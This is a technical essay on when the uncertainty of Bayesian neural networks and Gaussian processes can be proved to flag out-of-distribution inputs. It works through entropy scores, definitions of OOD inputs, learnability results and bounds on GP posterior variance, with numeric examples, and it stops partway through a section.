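# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs with Bayesian Neural Network Uncertainty: When It Can Be Justified Mathematically

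## What a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty is and why it is used to flag unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input is unlike the ones a model learned from. The need for it is easy to see in a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs, one per digit, and its last step, the softmax function, turns ten real numbers $z_0,\dots,z_9$ into the probabilities $e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which add up to 1 for any image. The network therefore assigns a digit even to a picture of a shoe. It has no output for "not a digit", and training does nothing to make the ten probabilities equal for a shoe, because the training loss counts errors only on digits.

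A network can also be very confident in the wrong digit. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a small image classifier on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it notMNIST, a collection of letters. After ordinary training, the median entropy of its predictions on the letters was almost zero, so for at least about half of them the network put nearly all its probability on a single digit. Rotating an MNIST 3 by 90 degrees was enough to produce a high probability for a wrong class.

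One proposed remedy is a Bayesian neural network (BNN), which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. A user can draw many networks from that distribution, run them on the same input, and treat disagreement among their predictions as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. This practice is widespread, but its mathematical justification covers considerably fewer cases than it is used in.

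### From weights to predictions

Collect all the adjustable numbers of a network in one vector $w$, and write $f(x;w)$ for the network's output at input $x$. The training data $D$ are $n$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. Before seeing any data, the modeller chooses a prior, a distribution over weights. The usual choice makes every weight an independent Gaussian around zero:

$$p(w)=\mathcal N(w;\,0,\,\sigma_0^2 I).$$

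People rarely have prior beliefs about individual weights, but predictions depend on the function-space prior, the distribution over functions that the architecture and the weight prior together imply. When $w$ is drawn at random from the weight prior, $f(\cdot\,;w)$ is a random function.

The likelihood measures how well a given $w$ accounts for the observed labels, with the inputs taken as given:

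$$p(D\mid w)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid f(x_i;w)).$$

Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

Ordinary training with weight decay amounts to keeping the single most probable $w$ and throwing the rest of the posterior away. A BNN keeps the whole distribution and averages over it. Its prediction at a new input $x^*$ is the predictive distribution

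$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid f(x^*;w))\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y^*\mid f(x^*;w_m)),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_M$ are draws from the posterior. Louizos and Welling used 100 draws. For a network of any useful size nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so in practice the draws come from an approximation to it, and the approximation can change the uncertainty a great deal.

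### Two kinds of uncertainty and three scores

A prediction can be uncertain even when the input is familiar. If a handwritten digit looks halfway between a 4 and a 9, even someone who knew the perfect digit classifier would not know which one the writer meant. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the label that remains even when the right function is known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function is right. More data can reduce it, and it is the more relevant kind for OOD detection. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes aleatoric uncertainty as "arguably" of little interest for this purpose. The digit example supports this view, since ambiguous digits appear in the training set too.

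For regression, where the label is a real number, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues split the variance of a prediction into a sum of two terms in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995). One term is for uncertainty about the weights and the other is for noise in the data. They also noted a third source of uncertainty that neither term covers, which is that the network may be the wrong model. D'Angelo and Henning also set this source aside by assuming that some setting of the weights reproduces the truth.

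Three scores are in common use. Write $p_m$ for the class probabilities from the $m$-th sampled network and $\bar p$ for their average. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the average,

$$H[\bar p]=-\sum_c \bar p_c\ln\bar p_c .$$

It is 0 when all the probability sits on one class and reaches $\ln 10\approx 2.303$ nats when a digit classifier spreads it evenly. (A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms.) Predictive entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. The mutual information between the label and the weights removes the aleatoric part by subtracting the entropy that the individual networks have on average:

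$$I=H[\bar p]-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[p_m].$$

It is zero exactly when all the sampled networks give the same probabilities. The remaining score is the variance of the outputs across the sampled networks. This is the natural choice for regression, and it can also be used on class probabilities.

A two-class problem with two sampled networks shows how much the scores can differ. The first column gives the probability each network assigns to class 1. Entropies and mutual information are in nats.

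| Probabilities of class 1 | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the networks | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.5 in both of the top two rows, so the predictive entropy is $\ln 2=0.693$ in each. But in the top row the two networks confidently predict different labels, while in the second row both assign each label a probability of 0.5. A detector that thresholds predictive entropy can't distinguish these cases, so if it flags the shoe, it will also flag the ambiguous scrawl.

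Much the same arithmetic applies to deep ensembles, a popular non-Bayesian relative of the BNN. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train a handful of networks (five by default) from different random starting points and average their predictions. In regression each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the variance of the mixture, with its terms rearranged, is

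$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\Big(\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m^2-\mu_*^2\Big),$$

with $\mu_*$ the average of the means. The bracket is the variance of the outputs. Two networks with means 1 and 3 and a noise variance of 0.25 each give a total of 1.25, of which 1 comes from disagreement. For classification they define disagreement as the summed Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between each member and the average. That sum is $M$ times the mutual information.

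Any of these scores becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold. To compare scores without picking a threshold, researchers commonly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input (one from the same source as the training inputs), with ties counting as half. Suppose two OOD images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two in-distribution images score 0.5 and 0.2. The OOD image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so even an excellent AUROC does not indicate where to set the threshold.

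### The case for using disagreement as a detector

The argument is a good one, and it starts from the likelihood. The data enter the posterior only through the values $f(x_i;w)$ at the training inputs. Take two weight settings $w$ and $w'$ whose functions coincide at all of those inputs and differ somewhere else. Their likelihoods are equal and cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{p(w\mid D)}{p(w'\mid D)}=\frac{p(w)}{p(w')}.$$

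Neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so for an input far from the training data, we expect many weight settings to fit every training label but give quite different outputs at that input. The labels don't distinguish between these settings, so if the prior allowed for all of them, the posterior does too. At the training inputs, a function loses likelihood with each label it misses, so the functions that remain probable agree with each other. If they are smooth, they also agree at nearby inputs. Disagreement should therefore be low close to the data and high far from it.

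If this method works, it requires few assumptions. The builder needs no examples of OOD inputs, which is useful because no one can list in advance everything a camera might see. The builder also needs no separate model of $p(x)$, the probability density of the training inputs, because the score is computed from the same posterior used for the predictions.

The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) gave a Bayesian treatment of network training that included error bars on the network's output. His companion paper on classifiers, *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992), proposed a "moderation" of the most probable network's outputs, in which averaging over the weights makes the probabilities less extreme where uncertainty about the weights makes the output uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and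 Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, credit MacKay with showing by experiment that a BNN's uncertainty is naturally high in regions without training data. Williams and colleagues described the intuition that error bars start out large under the prior, shrink near the data, and stay large further away. They said this intuition needed theoretical support and provided some for a restricted class of models.

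When BNNs came back into fashion in the 2010s, researchers turned the intuition into a benchmark. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed testing whether a network "knows what it knows" by evaluating it on a completely different dataset. They trained on MNIST and tested on notMNIST; trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and tested on CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles); and trained on the dogs in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and tested on its other images. In all three cases, predictive entropy on the unknown classes rose as they added networks to the ensemble. A single network cannot disagree with itself, so this rise is a fair measure of what disagreement contributes. In the MNIST experiment, the networks agreed more on "I" than on any other letter. The label "I" is as foreign to a digit classifier as "Q", but the pixels are hardly foreign because an "I" looks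 like a 1.

Louizos and Welling reused the letters test to compare ways of approximating a BNN's posterior. Their approximation gave confident predictions on letters less often than the alternatives. In a second experiment, they left five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) out of training and then measured predictive entropy on those classes. The network with plain weight decay was again the most overconfident, but the Bayesian variants with Gaussian priors had similar uncertainty, and the new method's advantage was mostly higher accuracy on the classes it had been trained on. Both experiments used predictive entropy as the score, which does not separate disagreement between sampled networks from uncertainty within each one.

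Results of this kind rank approximations against each other. They are weaker evidence about the exact posterior, which none of these experiments computed. An approximation could do better than others on letters because it is closer to the exact posterior, or because it differs from the exact posterior in a way that happens to help. D'Angelo and Henning complain that the practice of introducing new inference methods with OOD benchmarks "creates the false impression that the true posterior is a good OOD detector". They list seven papers that did this, including Louizos and Welling's and two of their own earlier papers.

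### The assumption, and where it holds

As D'Angelo and Henning formulate it, the argument holds only if the functions in the posterior agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones. Bayes' rule does not guarantee either condition. They show this with a model class of only two functions, $g$ and $h$, that differ at every input. Data from $g$ on a bounded interval soon rule out $h$, and the epistemic uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, including far from the data.

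For example, let $g(x)=0$ and $h(x)=1$ for all $x$, with equal prior probability and label noise of variance 1. Each data point adds half a nat, on average, to the log odds in favour of $g$. If twenty points with inputs between 0 and 1 add the average amount, the odds against $h$ are $e^{10}$ to 1, about 22,000 to 1, and the variance between the two functions drops from 0.25 to about 0.00005. This variance is the same at $x=0.5$ and $x=1000$, so it is useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though the inference is exact and the model is correct.

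A neural network is a much richer class than two constants, and defenders of the method rely on that richness. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) describes the case for BNNs as having two ingredients, epistemic uncertainty and a rich hypothesis space. But a rich class may contain functions that disagree far from the data while the prior gives them almost no weight, and then the posterior will not show the disagreement either. By the ratio formula above, when the data don't distinguish between functions, the prior determines their relative posterior weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already warned that convenient priors can lead to unreasonable uncertainties, and that even exact Bayesian averaging has no guarantee once the inputs shift and the model is wrong.

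A suitable prior is easier to see if we put a distribution directly on functions instead of on weights. A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ specify it completely. The kernel gives the prior covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior is also a GP, and matrix algebra gives its mean and variance exactly, so its uncertainty far from the data is not an artifact of approximation.

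The kernel that matters most for OOD detection is the RBF (radial basis function) kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\Big),$$

which depends only on the distance between the inputs. The length scale $l$ sets how quickly it falls off. Two function values at the same input have correlation 1. At a distance of $l$ the correlation is 0.61, at $2l$ it is 0.14, and at $3l$ about 0.01. An observation therefore pins the function down nearby and carries almost no information three length scales away, where the variance stays close to its prior value. D'Angelo and Henning name GP regression with this kernel as a method that does satisfy the assumption.

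In 1996 Radford Neal showed that a BNN with one hidden layer and a suitable weight prior becomes a GP as the layer grows infinitely wide, and others later extended the result to deeper networks. This GP's kernel depends on the network's activation function, the fixed nonlinearity that each unit applies to its input. ReLU, the common choice that replaces negative values with zero, does not give the RBF kernel.

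## Define what the detector should flag

A guarantee for a detector might be that every OOD input scores above $t$ and at most 5% of in-distribution inputs do. Proving this requires first defining which inputs are OOD. D'Angelo and Henning point out that no universal mathematical definition of an OOD input exists, and that many methods only implicitly define one as any input the method flags. Under that definition a detector cannot be wrong, so a guarantee for it is uninformative.

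In their analysis, they count an input as OOD if it is unlikely under $p(x)$ or outside its support, though they do not claim that this is a meaningful definition. The reasoning comes from Henning and colleagues, who "boldly assume" that the training data are enough to learn the labels well wherever $p(x)$ is high, so the predictions that can't be trusted are those for the remaining inputs.

### Four candidates

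| An input is OOD if | A proof has to show that |
|---|---|
| its density is low, $p(x)\le\lambda$ | the score is above $t$ where $p(x)\le\lambda$ and below $t$ elsewhere |
| it lies outside the support of $p(x)$ | the score is below $t$ on the support and above $t$ off it |
| it came from another distribution $q$ | the error is small for every $q$ the detector might meet |
| its true class is absent from training | new classes score higher than known ones, even when they look alike |

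These definitions classify some ordinary inputs differently. A letter "I" shown to a digit classifier belongs to a class absent from the training data, but its density under the digit distribution may be high because it looks like a 1. A photographic negative of a 7 is still a 7, but it almost certainly lies outside that distribution's support. The last definition does not apply to regression, which has no classes.

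For the density definition, someone has to choose $\lambda$. A common choice makes the accepted region hold 95% of the probability, which means that 5% of perfectly ordinary inputs are OOD by definition. The 95% requirement does not single out a region either, as Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, illustrate with a standard Gaussian. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of the probability, but so does everything except a sliver between −0.063 and 0.063 around the peak. Density favours the first region. (In high dimensions the peak can be a very untypical place, which has led some researchers to use "typical sets" instead.)

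Defining OOD inputs as those outside the support needs no $\lambda$, but a little noise can change which images count as OOD. Le Lan and Dinh observe that even slight Gaussian noise on the training images makes the density positive everywhere in pixel space, so no image is OOD. D'Angelo and Henning raise the opposite worry that, if images lie on a thin surface within the space of all pixel values, a little noise pushes a good digit off the surface and so outside the support. A proof also can't guarantee high scores immediately outside the support, only at some distance from it. A network's output normally changes continuously with its input, and so does the variance across any fixed set of sampled networks, so the score just outside the support is almost the same as at its edge.

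Benchmarks that compare one dataset with another use the third definition, in which OOD describes where an input came from. The same input can come from either source. Suppose in-distribution inputs are uniform on $[0,2]$, OOD inputs are uniform on $[1,3]$, and half the test inputs come from each. Half of all test inputs then fall between 1 and 2, where both origins are equally likely, so even a detector built with full knowledge of both distributions is wrong a quarter of the time.

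A proof about new classes needs an assumption that connects classes to inputs, because $p(x)$ does not identify the class of an image. If the builder assumes that new classes never produce an image that known classes could produce, the problem becomes detecting images outside the support of the known classes' distribution.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a model's only input is the size of a cubic box, and the edge length $x$, in metres, has density $p(x)=2x$ between 0 and 1. Someone could equally well record the area of a face, $x^2$, or the volume, $x^3$. Each number determines the others, so no information is lost. For an invertible change of variable $z=f(x)$, the density becomes

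$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|},$$

because a small interval keeps its probability while its length changes by the factor $|f'(x)|$. For a box with a 0.2-metre edge and one with a 0.8-metre edge, this gives:

| Recorded quantity | Density at the small box | Density at the large box |
|---|---|---|
| Edge length, $x$ | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Face area, $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Volume, $x^3$ | 3.33 | 0.83 |

A detector that flags the box with the lower probability density will flag the small box if the records list edge lengths and the large box if they list volumes. If the records list areas, the two boxes have equal density.

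Le Lan and Dinh prove much more general versions of this. For a positive density on a convex region, they construct a continuous, invertible change of coordinates that stretches only one coordinate and gives each point a chosen density, provided the chosen values vary continuously and stay above some positive number. Even if the distribution is fixed in advance, for example as a standard Gaussian, a local twist of the space in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

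These maps are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely tamper with features to fool a detector, but their pixel example uses plain RGB values. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are close to black. The white and near-black pixels both have a density of about 0.001, because the near-black ones occupy 1,000 times as much volume in colour space. Only the grey stands out by density, at 0.0001, although it looks nearly black and most people would call the white pixels the outliers.

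Their conclusion rests on the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the verdict on an object should not depend on which invertible description of it someone chose. A builder can reject this principle on the grounds that the coordinates express knowledge about the problem. That is a fair reply, but it makes the coordinates part of the definition, so they need their own defence. Distance also depends on the coordinates. Boxes with edges of 0.2 and 0.4 metres are as far apart in edge length as boxes with edges of 0.6 and 0.8 metres, but the gap in volume is more than five times as large for the second pair. An RBF kernel is computed from distance, so a proof that relies on one also depends on the choice of coordinates.

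Membership of the support and the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, for a stated OOD distribution $q$, stay the same under a continuous, invertible change of coordinates $f$. In the ratio, the factor $|f'(x)|$ cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recall Bishop's interpretation of thresholding $p(x)$ as thresholding this ratio with a uniform $q$. Under this interpretation, the low-density definition assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates.

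### What any method can learn from in-distribution data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, found that whether any algorithm, including a BNN, can detect OOD inputs without seeing OOD examples depends on which pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions it might face. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory from error rates to the AUROC. They define OOD inputs as those from classes absent from the in-distribution data, though most of their conditions for learnability concern the distributions' supports.

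Detection is learnable, in their sense, if one algorithm works for all the allowed pairs. Given $n$ labelled in-distribution examples, its expected error may exceed the lowest achievable in its class of detectors by at most $\epsilon(n)$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows and is the same for every pair. Let $\alpha$ be the unknown share of OOD inputs at test time, and let $R_{\rm in}(h)$ and $R_{\rm out}(h)$ be the errors of detector $h$ on the two kinds of input. A necessary condition is that, for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

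$$\inf_h\big[(1-\alpha)R_{\rm in}(h)+\alpha R_{\rm out}(h)\big]=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\rm in}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\rm out}(h),$$

where $\inf$ is the lowest value that detectors in the class can reach or approach. The training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so a single detector has to be nearly optimal for all values at once. The two overlapping intervals break the condition. Accepting everything gives $R_{\rm in}=0$ and rejecting everything gives $R_{\rm out}=0$, so the right side is zero, while at $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the left side is $\tfrac14$.

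It follows that no algorithm can learn detection over all possible pairs, unless its class of detectors is trivial. Disjoint supports remove the overlap, but Fang and colleagues prove that learning still fails when three conditions hold together: every input is rejected by at least one detector in the class, there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept, and the class has finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that detectors in the class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In standard supervised learning, finite VC dimension normally ensures learnability.

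For fully connected ReLU networks, under a mild condition on the loss, they show that some architecture makes detection learnable over all pairs with disjoint supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for the result to help in practice. A 28-by-28 greyscale image with 256 levels per pixel can take $256^{784}$ values, about $10^{1888}$. A detector could accept only the images it has already seen. With disjoint supports, it would never accept an OOD image, but it would keep rejecting in-distribution images until the training set covered nearly all of them, which no training set will.

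Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the requirement by letting the necessary sample size depend on the distribution. They showed that disjoint supports are still not enough to guarantee that OOD detection is learnable, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Infinitely many supports could have produced any finite sample, so a region without training points might belong to either the in-distribution support or the OOD support.

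Detection becomes learnable if the in-distribution and OOD supports are always more than a distance $\tau$ apart. A detector can then accept exactly the inputs within $\tau$ of a training point without ever accepting an OOD input. As the sample grows, the balls of radius $\tau$ around the training points come to cover almost all the in-distribution probability. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this kind of procedure learns detection, and that one sample size works for all in-distribution supports of bounded diameter. However, the number of balls needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. They also prove that detection can be learned without a fixed gap if the supports are disjoint and either the in-distribution or the OOD densities are smooth enough.

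Fang and colleagues also find that a nearest-neighbour detector is consistent if there is a gap, the input space is closed and bounded, and the in-distribution classification task is learnable. They are less hopeful about "near-OOD" tasks, in which they include MNIST against notMNIST, because the two distributions may overlap.

The impossibility results apply to BNNs like any other method, but the positive results cover only particular algorithms. Extending them to BNNs requires a proof that disagreement under the posterior behaves like distance to the training points. For such a proof, "farther than $\tau$ from the support, in stated coordinates" is a better target than "outside the support", because a continuous score can meet it.

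### Why the input density is missing from the posterior

Nothing in the construction of a BNN refers to $p(x)$. In the posterior over weights, every factor after the prior is the probability of a label at a given input. One might hope to fix this by adding a model of the inputs, $p(x\mid\phi)$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own. If the prior treats $\phi$ and $w$ as independent, the joint posterior splits in two:

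$$p(w,\phi\mid D)\propto\Big[p(\phi)\prod_i p(x_i\mid\phi)\Big]\Big[p(w)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\Big].$$

The second bracket is the same posterior over $w$ as before, and neither knowing $p(x)$ exactly nor adding more unlabelled digits would change it. The input density affects the weights only indirectly, by determining where the labelled examples fall. Away from those examples, the uncertainty is whatever remains of the prior after the labels rule out the functions that fit them badly.

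Under the prior in the earlier example, with $g(x)=0$ and $h(x)=1$, twenty average labels between 0 and 1 removed nearly all the disagreement even at $x=1000$, which is OOD by both the density and the support definitions.

We now add a third function, $r$, with $r(x)=0$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 and $r(x)=1$ everywhere else. It equals $g$ on the training interval, so no dataset from that interval can change the odds between $r$ and $g$. The table gives the variance of the function values for three priors, each of which splits the weight not on $r$ equally between $g$ and $h$.

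| Prior weight of $r$ | 20 points: at $x=0.5$ | 20 points: at $x=1000$ | Unlimited data: at $x=0.5$ | Unlimited data: at $x=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.000023 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.000045 | 0.000047 | 0 | 0.000002 |

Every row has the same data and the same true function. With a prior weight of one third on $r$, the variance is an excellent detector and improves with more data. In the bottom row, $r$ has so little weight that, even with unlimited data, 100 functions drawn from the posterior have about one chance in 5,000 of including it, so they will almost always agree at $x=1000$.

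D'Angelo and Henning call this lasting disagreement "epistemic" for lack of a better word, though they note that the term is awkward because no amount of data from the training distribution reduces the disagreement. There may not even be a correct label to learn, since the process that produced the digit labels does not define one for a picture of a shirt.

The function $r$ works because it starts to differ from $g$ exactly at the edge of the training interval, which a builder seldom knows in advance. If the training inputs had ranged from 0 to 2, the labels between 1 and 2 would have ruled out $r$ as well as $h$, and the variance would again have been zero everywhere. The variance at 1000 would also have been no higher than at 0.5 if $r$ had differed from $g$ only between 5 and 6. A useful prior therefore has to give substantial weight to functions that differ from one another wherever training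 data might be missing.

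## Start from the case that can be proved: Gaussian process regression with a distance-based kernel

Gaussian process (GP) regression with an RBF kernel has an exact formula for the posterior variance, so a builder can prove or refute claims about the detector with a few lines of algebra.

### The variance formula has no labels in it

Suppose each label is $y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where $f$ has a GP prior with mean zero and kernel $k$, and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian with variance $s$. Write $K$ for the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values $k(x_i,x_j)$ between training inputs, and $\mathbf k_*$ for the column of kernel values $k(x^*,x_i)$ between the new input and each training input. The posterior variance of $f(x^*)$ is

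$$v(x^*)=k(x^*,x^*)-\mathbf k_*^\top(K+sI)^{-1}\mathbf k_*.$$

The term $k(x^*,x^*)$ is the prior variance, which is 1 everywhere for the RBF kernel. The other term is the reduction due to the data, which is never negative. It shrinks towards zero as $x^*$ moves away from the data, because the kernel values in $\mathbf k_*$ shrink towards zero. The matrix $K+sI$ is the prior covariance of the labels. Multiplying by its inverse discounts noisy labels and stops near-duplicate training points from counting twice.

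With a single training point at distance $r$ from $x^*$, the formula reduces to $1-e^{-r^2/l^2}/(1+s)$. For $s=0.02$, the variance is 0.02 at the training point, 0.64 one length scale away and 0.98 two length scales away. The variance of a new label is larger than the variance of $f(x^*)$ by $s$ everywhere, so the ranking of inputs is the same.

The variance formula does not contain the labels $y_i$. For a fixed kernel and noise level, we could therefore compute the variance before labelling the data, and shuffling the labels would change the predictions but not the detector. In the earlier example with the constant functions $g$ and $h$, however, the labels determined how fast the disagreement vanished.

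This has a non-Bayesian explanation. Kanagawa et al. (2018) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* that, when the measurements have no noise, the GP's error estimate at $x^*$ equals the largest error its prediction can make there if the true function has a norm of at most 1. The norm is a measure of roughness defined by the kernel. This worst-case error depends on where the measurements were taken, but not on their results.

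### How far the density comparison holds

D'Angelo and Henning rewrite the formula as

$$v(x^*)=k(x^*,x^*)-\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i(x^*)\,k(x^*,x_i),\qquad \beta(x^*)=(K+sI)^{-1}\mathbf k_*.$$

The sum consists of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs, so it resembles a kernel density estimate (KDE) of $p(x)$, which averages such bumps. They conclude that the uncertainty is, loosely, a constant minus $p(x)$. Their plots fit this description. With 20 training points from two round clusters in the plane, the posterior standard deviation is low on the clusters and high elsewhere.

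But a KDE gives every bump the same positive weight, while $\beta_i$ depends on $x^*$ and on all the training inputs. The supplement to their paper asserts that the weights are never negative, as does the supplement to the workshop version by Henning and colleagues. A two-point example contradicts this. Put training inputs at 0 and 1, with $l=1$ and $s=0.01$, and compute the variance at $-1$:

| Training inputs | Weight of the point at 0 | Weight of the point at 1 | Variance at −1 |
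|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 0.60 | – | 0.636 |
| 1 only | – | 0.13 | 0.982 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.81 | −0.35 | 0.555 |

The negative weight comes from extrapolation. The GP's prediction at $x^*$ is $\sum_i\beta_i y_i$, with the same weights. If the labels at 0 and 1 are $a$ and $b$, a straight line through them gives $2a-b$ at $-1$, and the GP's $0.81a-0.35b$ is a damped version of that. The two points together also give information about the slope, so adding the point at 1 lowers the variance by 0.08 when the point at 0 is already there, but by only 0.02 when there are no other training points. In a KDE, the height of the bump on one training point does not depend on the other points.

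Statisticians call the large-sample version of these weights the equivalent kernel. *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects* (2021) notes that it resembles the vector $(K+sI)^{-1}\mathbf k_*$, and *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* (2017) traces the term to work on smoothing splines. For dense, evenly spread inputs, the equivalent kernel is the inverse Fourier transform of $S(\omega)/(S(\omega)+\lambda)$, where $S$ is the Fourier transform of $k$ and $\lambda$ falls as the data become denser or less noisy. With an RBF kernel and a small $\lambda$, this ratio stays near 1 at low frequencies and then drops sharply to 0, so its inverse transform oscillates and takes negative values, much like $\sin(x)/x$. Adding more data will not make the weights non-negative.

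The exponential kernel $e^{-|x-x'|/l}$, which is rougher than the RBF kernel, never produces a negative weight in one dimension. In the example, it gives weights of 0.36 and 0.002. The supplements' claim is true for this kernel in one dimension, but they state it for the RBF kernel.

The comparison with a KDE is therefore an analogy, but part of it survives as an inequality. The eigenvalues of $K$ are non-negative and add up to $n$, because every diagonal entry is 1. Those of $K+sI$ then lie between $s$ and $n+s$, which gives

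$$1-\frac ns\,q(x^*)\;\le\; v(x^*)\;\le\;1-\frac{n}{n+s}\,q(x^*),\qquad q(x^*)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\lVert x^*-x_i\rVert^2/l^2}.$$

Up to a constant factor, $q$ is a KDE with Gaussian bumps of width $l/\sqrt2$. With $n=20$ and a very large noise variance of $s=100$, the predictive variance lies between $1-0.2q$ and $1-0.17q$, so "a constant minus the density" is nearly correct, but the variance never falls below 0.8. With $s=0.02$, the value in D'Angelo and Henning's experiments, the bounds are $1-1000q$ and $1-0.999q$, which are far enough apart to allow very different behaviour.

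### Two bounds a builder can use

If the nearest training point is at distance $r$, no term in $q$ exceeds $e^{-r^2/l^2}$. The lower limit becomes

$$v(x^*)\ge 1-\frac ns\,e^{-r^2/l^2}.$$

For an upper bound, suppose that $m$ training points lie within distance $r$ and ignore all the others. Removing data never lowers a GP's variance, so the upper limit for those $m$ points alone is still valid:

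$$v(x^*)\le 1-\frac{e^{-r^2/l^2}}{1+s/m}.$$

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, state this upper bound for any kernel that depends only on distance and decreases with it. They also prove a looser version for all Lipschitz kernels, whose values change at a limited rate. The bound for $m=1$ is older, and it stays at or above $s/(1+s)$ however much data arrives. They wanted to show that the variance becomes small near data, for uses such as controllers that learn while running. A detector also needs the lower bound, which ensures that the variance stays large far from the data.

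With $n=20$ and $s=0.02$, the lower bound exceeds 0.9 once $r$ is more than about 3.0 length scales. Henning and colleagues used these values with $l=1$ for their two clusters, centred at $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$. The guarantee covers everything more than about 3 units from all the training points, but not the gap between the clusters, because the midpoint is only 2.8 units from each centre and will be even closer to many training points.

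Another of their datasets has 50 points on two concentric rings, one between radii 3 and 4 and the other between 8 and 9. Every training point is at least 3 units from the common centre, so the bound guarantees a variance of at least 0.69 there. Halfway between the rings, the nearest points may be only 2 units away, and the bound is negative, so it gives no information. Their plots show high uncertainty in both places with the RBF kernel, but this bound proves it only for the centre.

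For $n=20$, $s=0.02$ and a threshold of 0.6, the two bounds together guarantee that the detector accepts every input within 0.95 length scales of a training point and flags every input more than 2.80 length scales from all of them. Between these distances, the bounds don't determine whether the detector flags an input. Suppose in-distribution inputs always fall within a distance $\rho$ of some training point, and OOD inputs are always more than $\tau$ from all of them. If $\tau$ is at least about three times $\rho$, we can choose a length scale for which the detector accepts every in-distribution input and flags every OOD input. With 60,000 training points and the same noise and threshold, this guarantee requires a ratio of 4.2.

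Separating the same inputs with a threshold on the distance to the nearest training point only requires $\tau \ge \rho$. Garov and Chaudhuri proved learnability for this kind of detector. The GP variance has a weaker guarantee, but its advantage is that it comes from the same model as the predictions.

### Distance or density

Suppose $m$ training points all lie at one spot, half a length scale from $x^*$. The upper bound is then the exact variance, because $m$ measurements at one spot are worth a single measurement with noise variance $s/m$. A KDE at $x^*$ that counted points without dividing by $n$ would grow in proportion to $m$, but the variance behaves quite differently:

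| Training points at the spot | Variance with $s=0.02$ | Variance with $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

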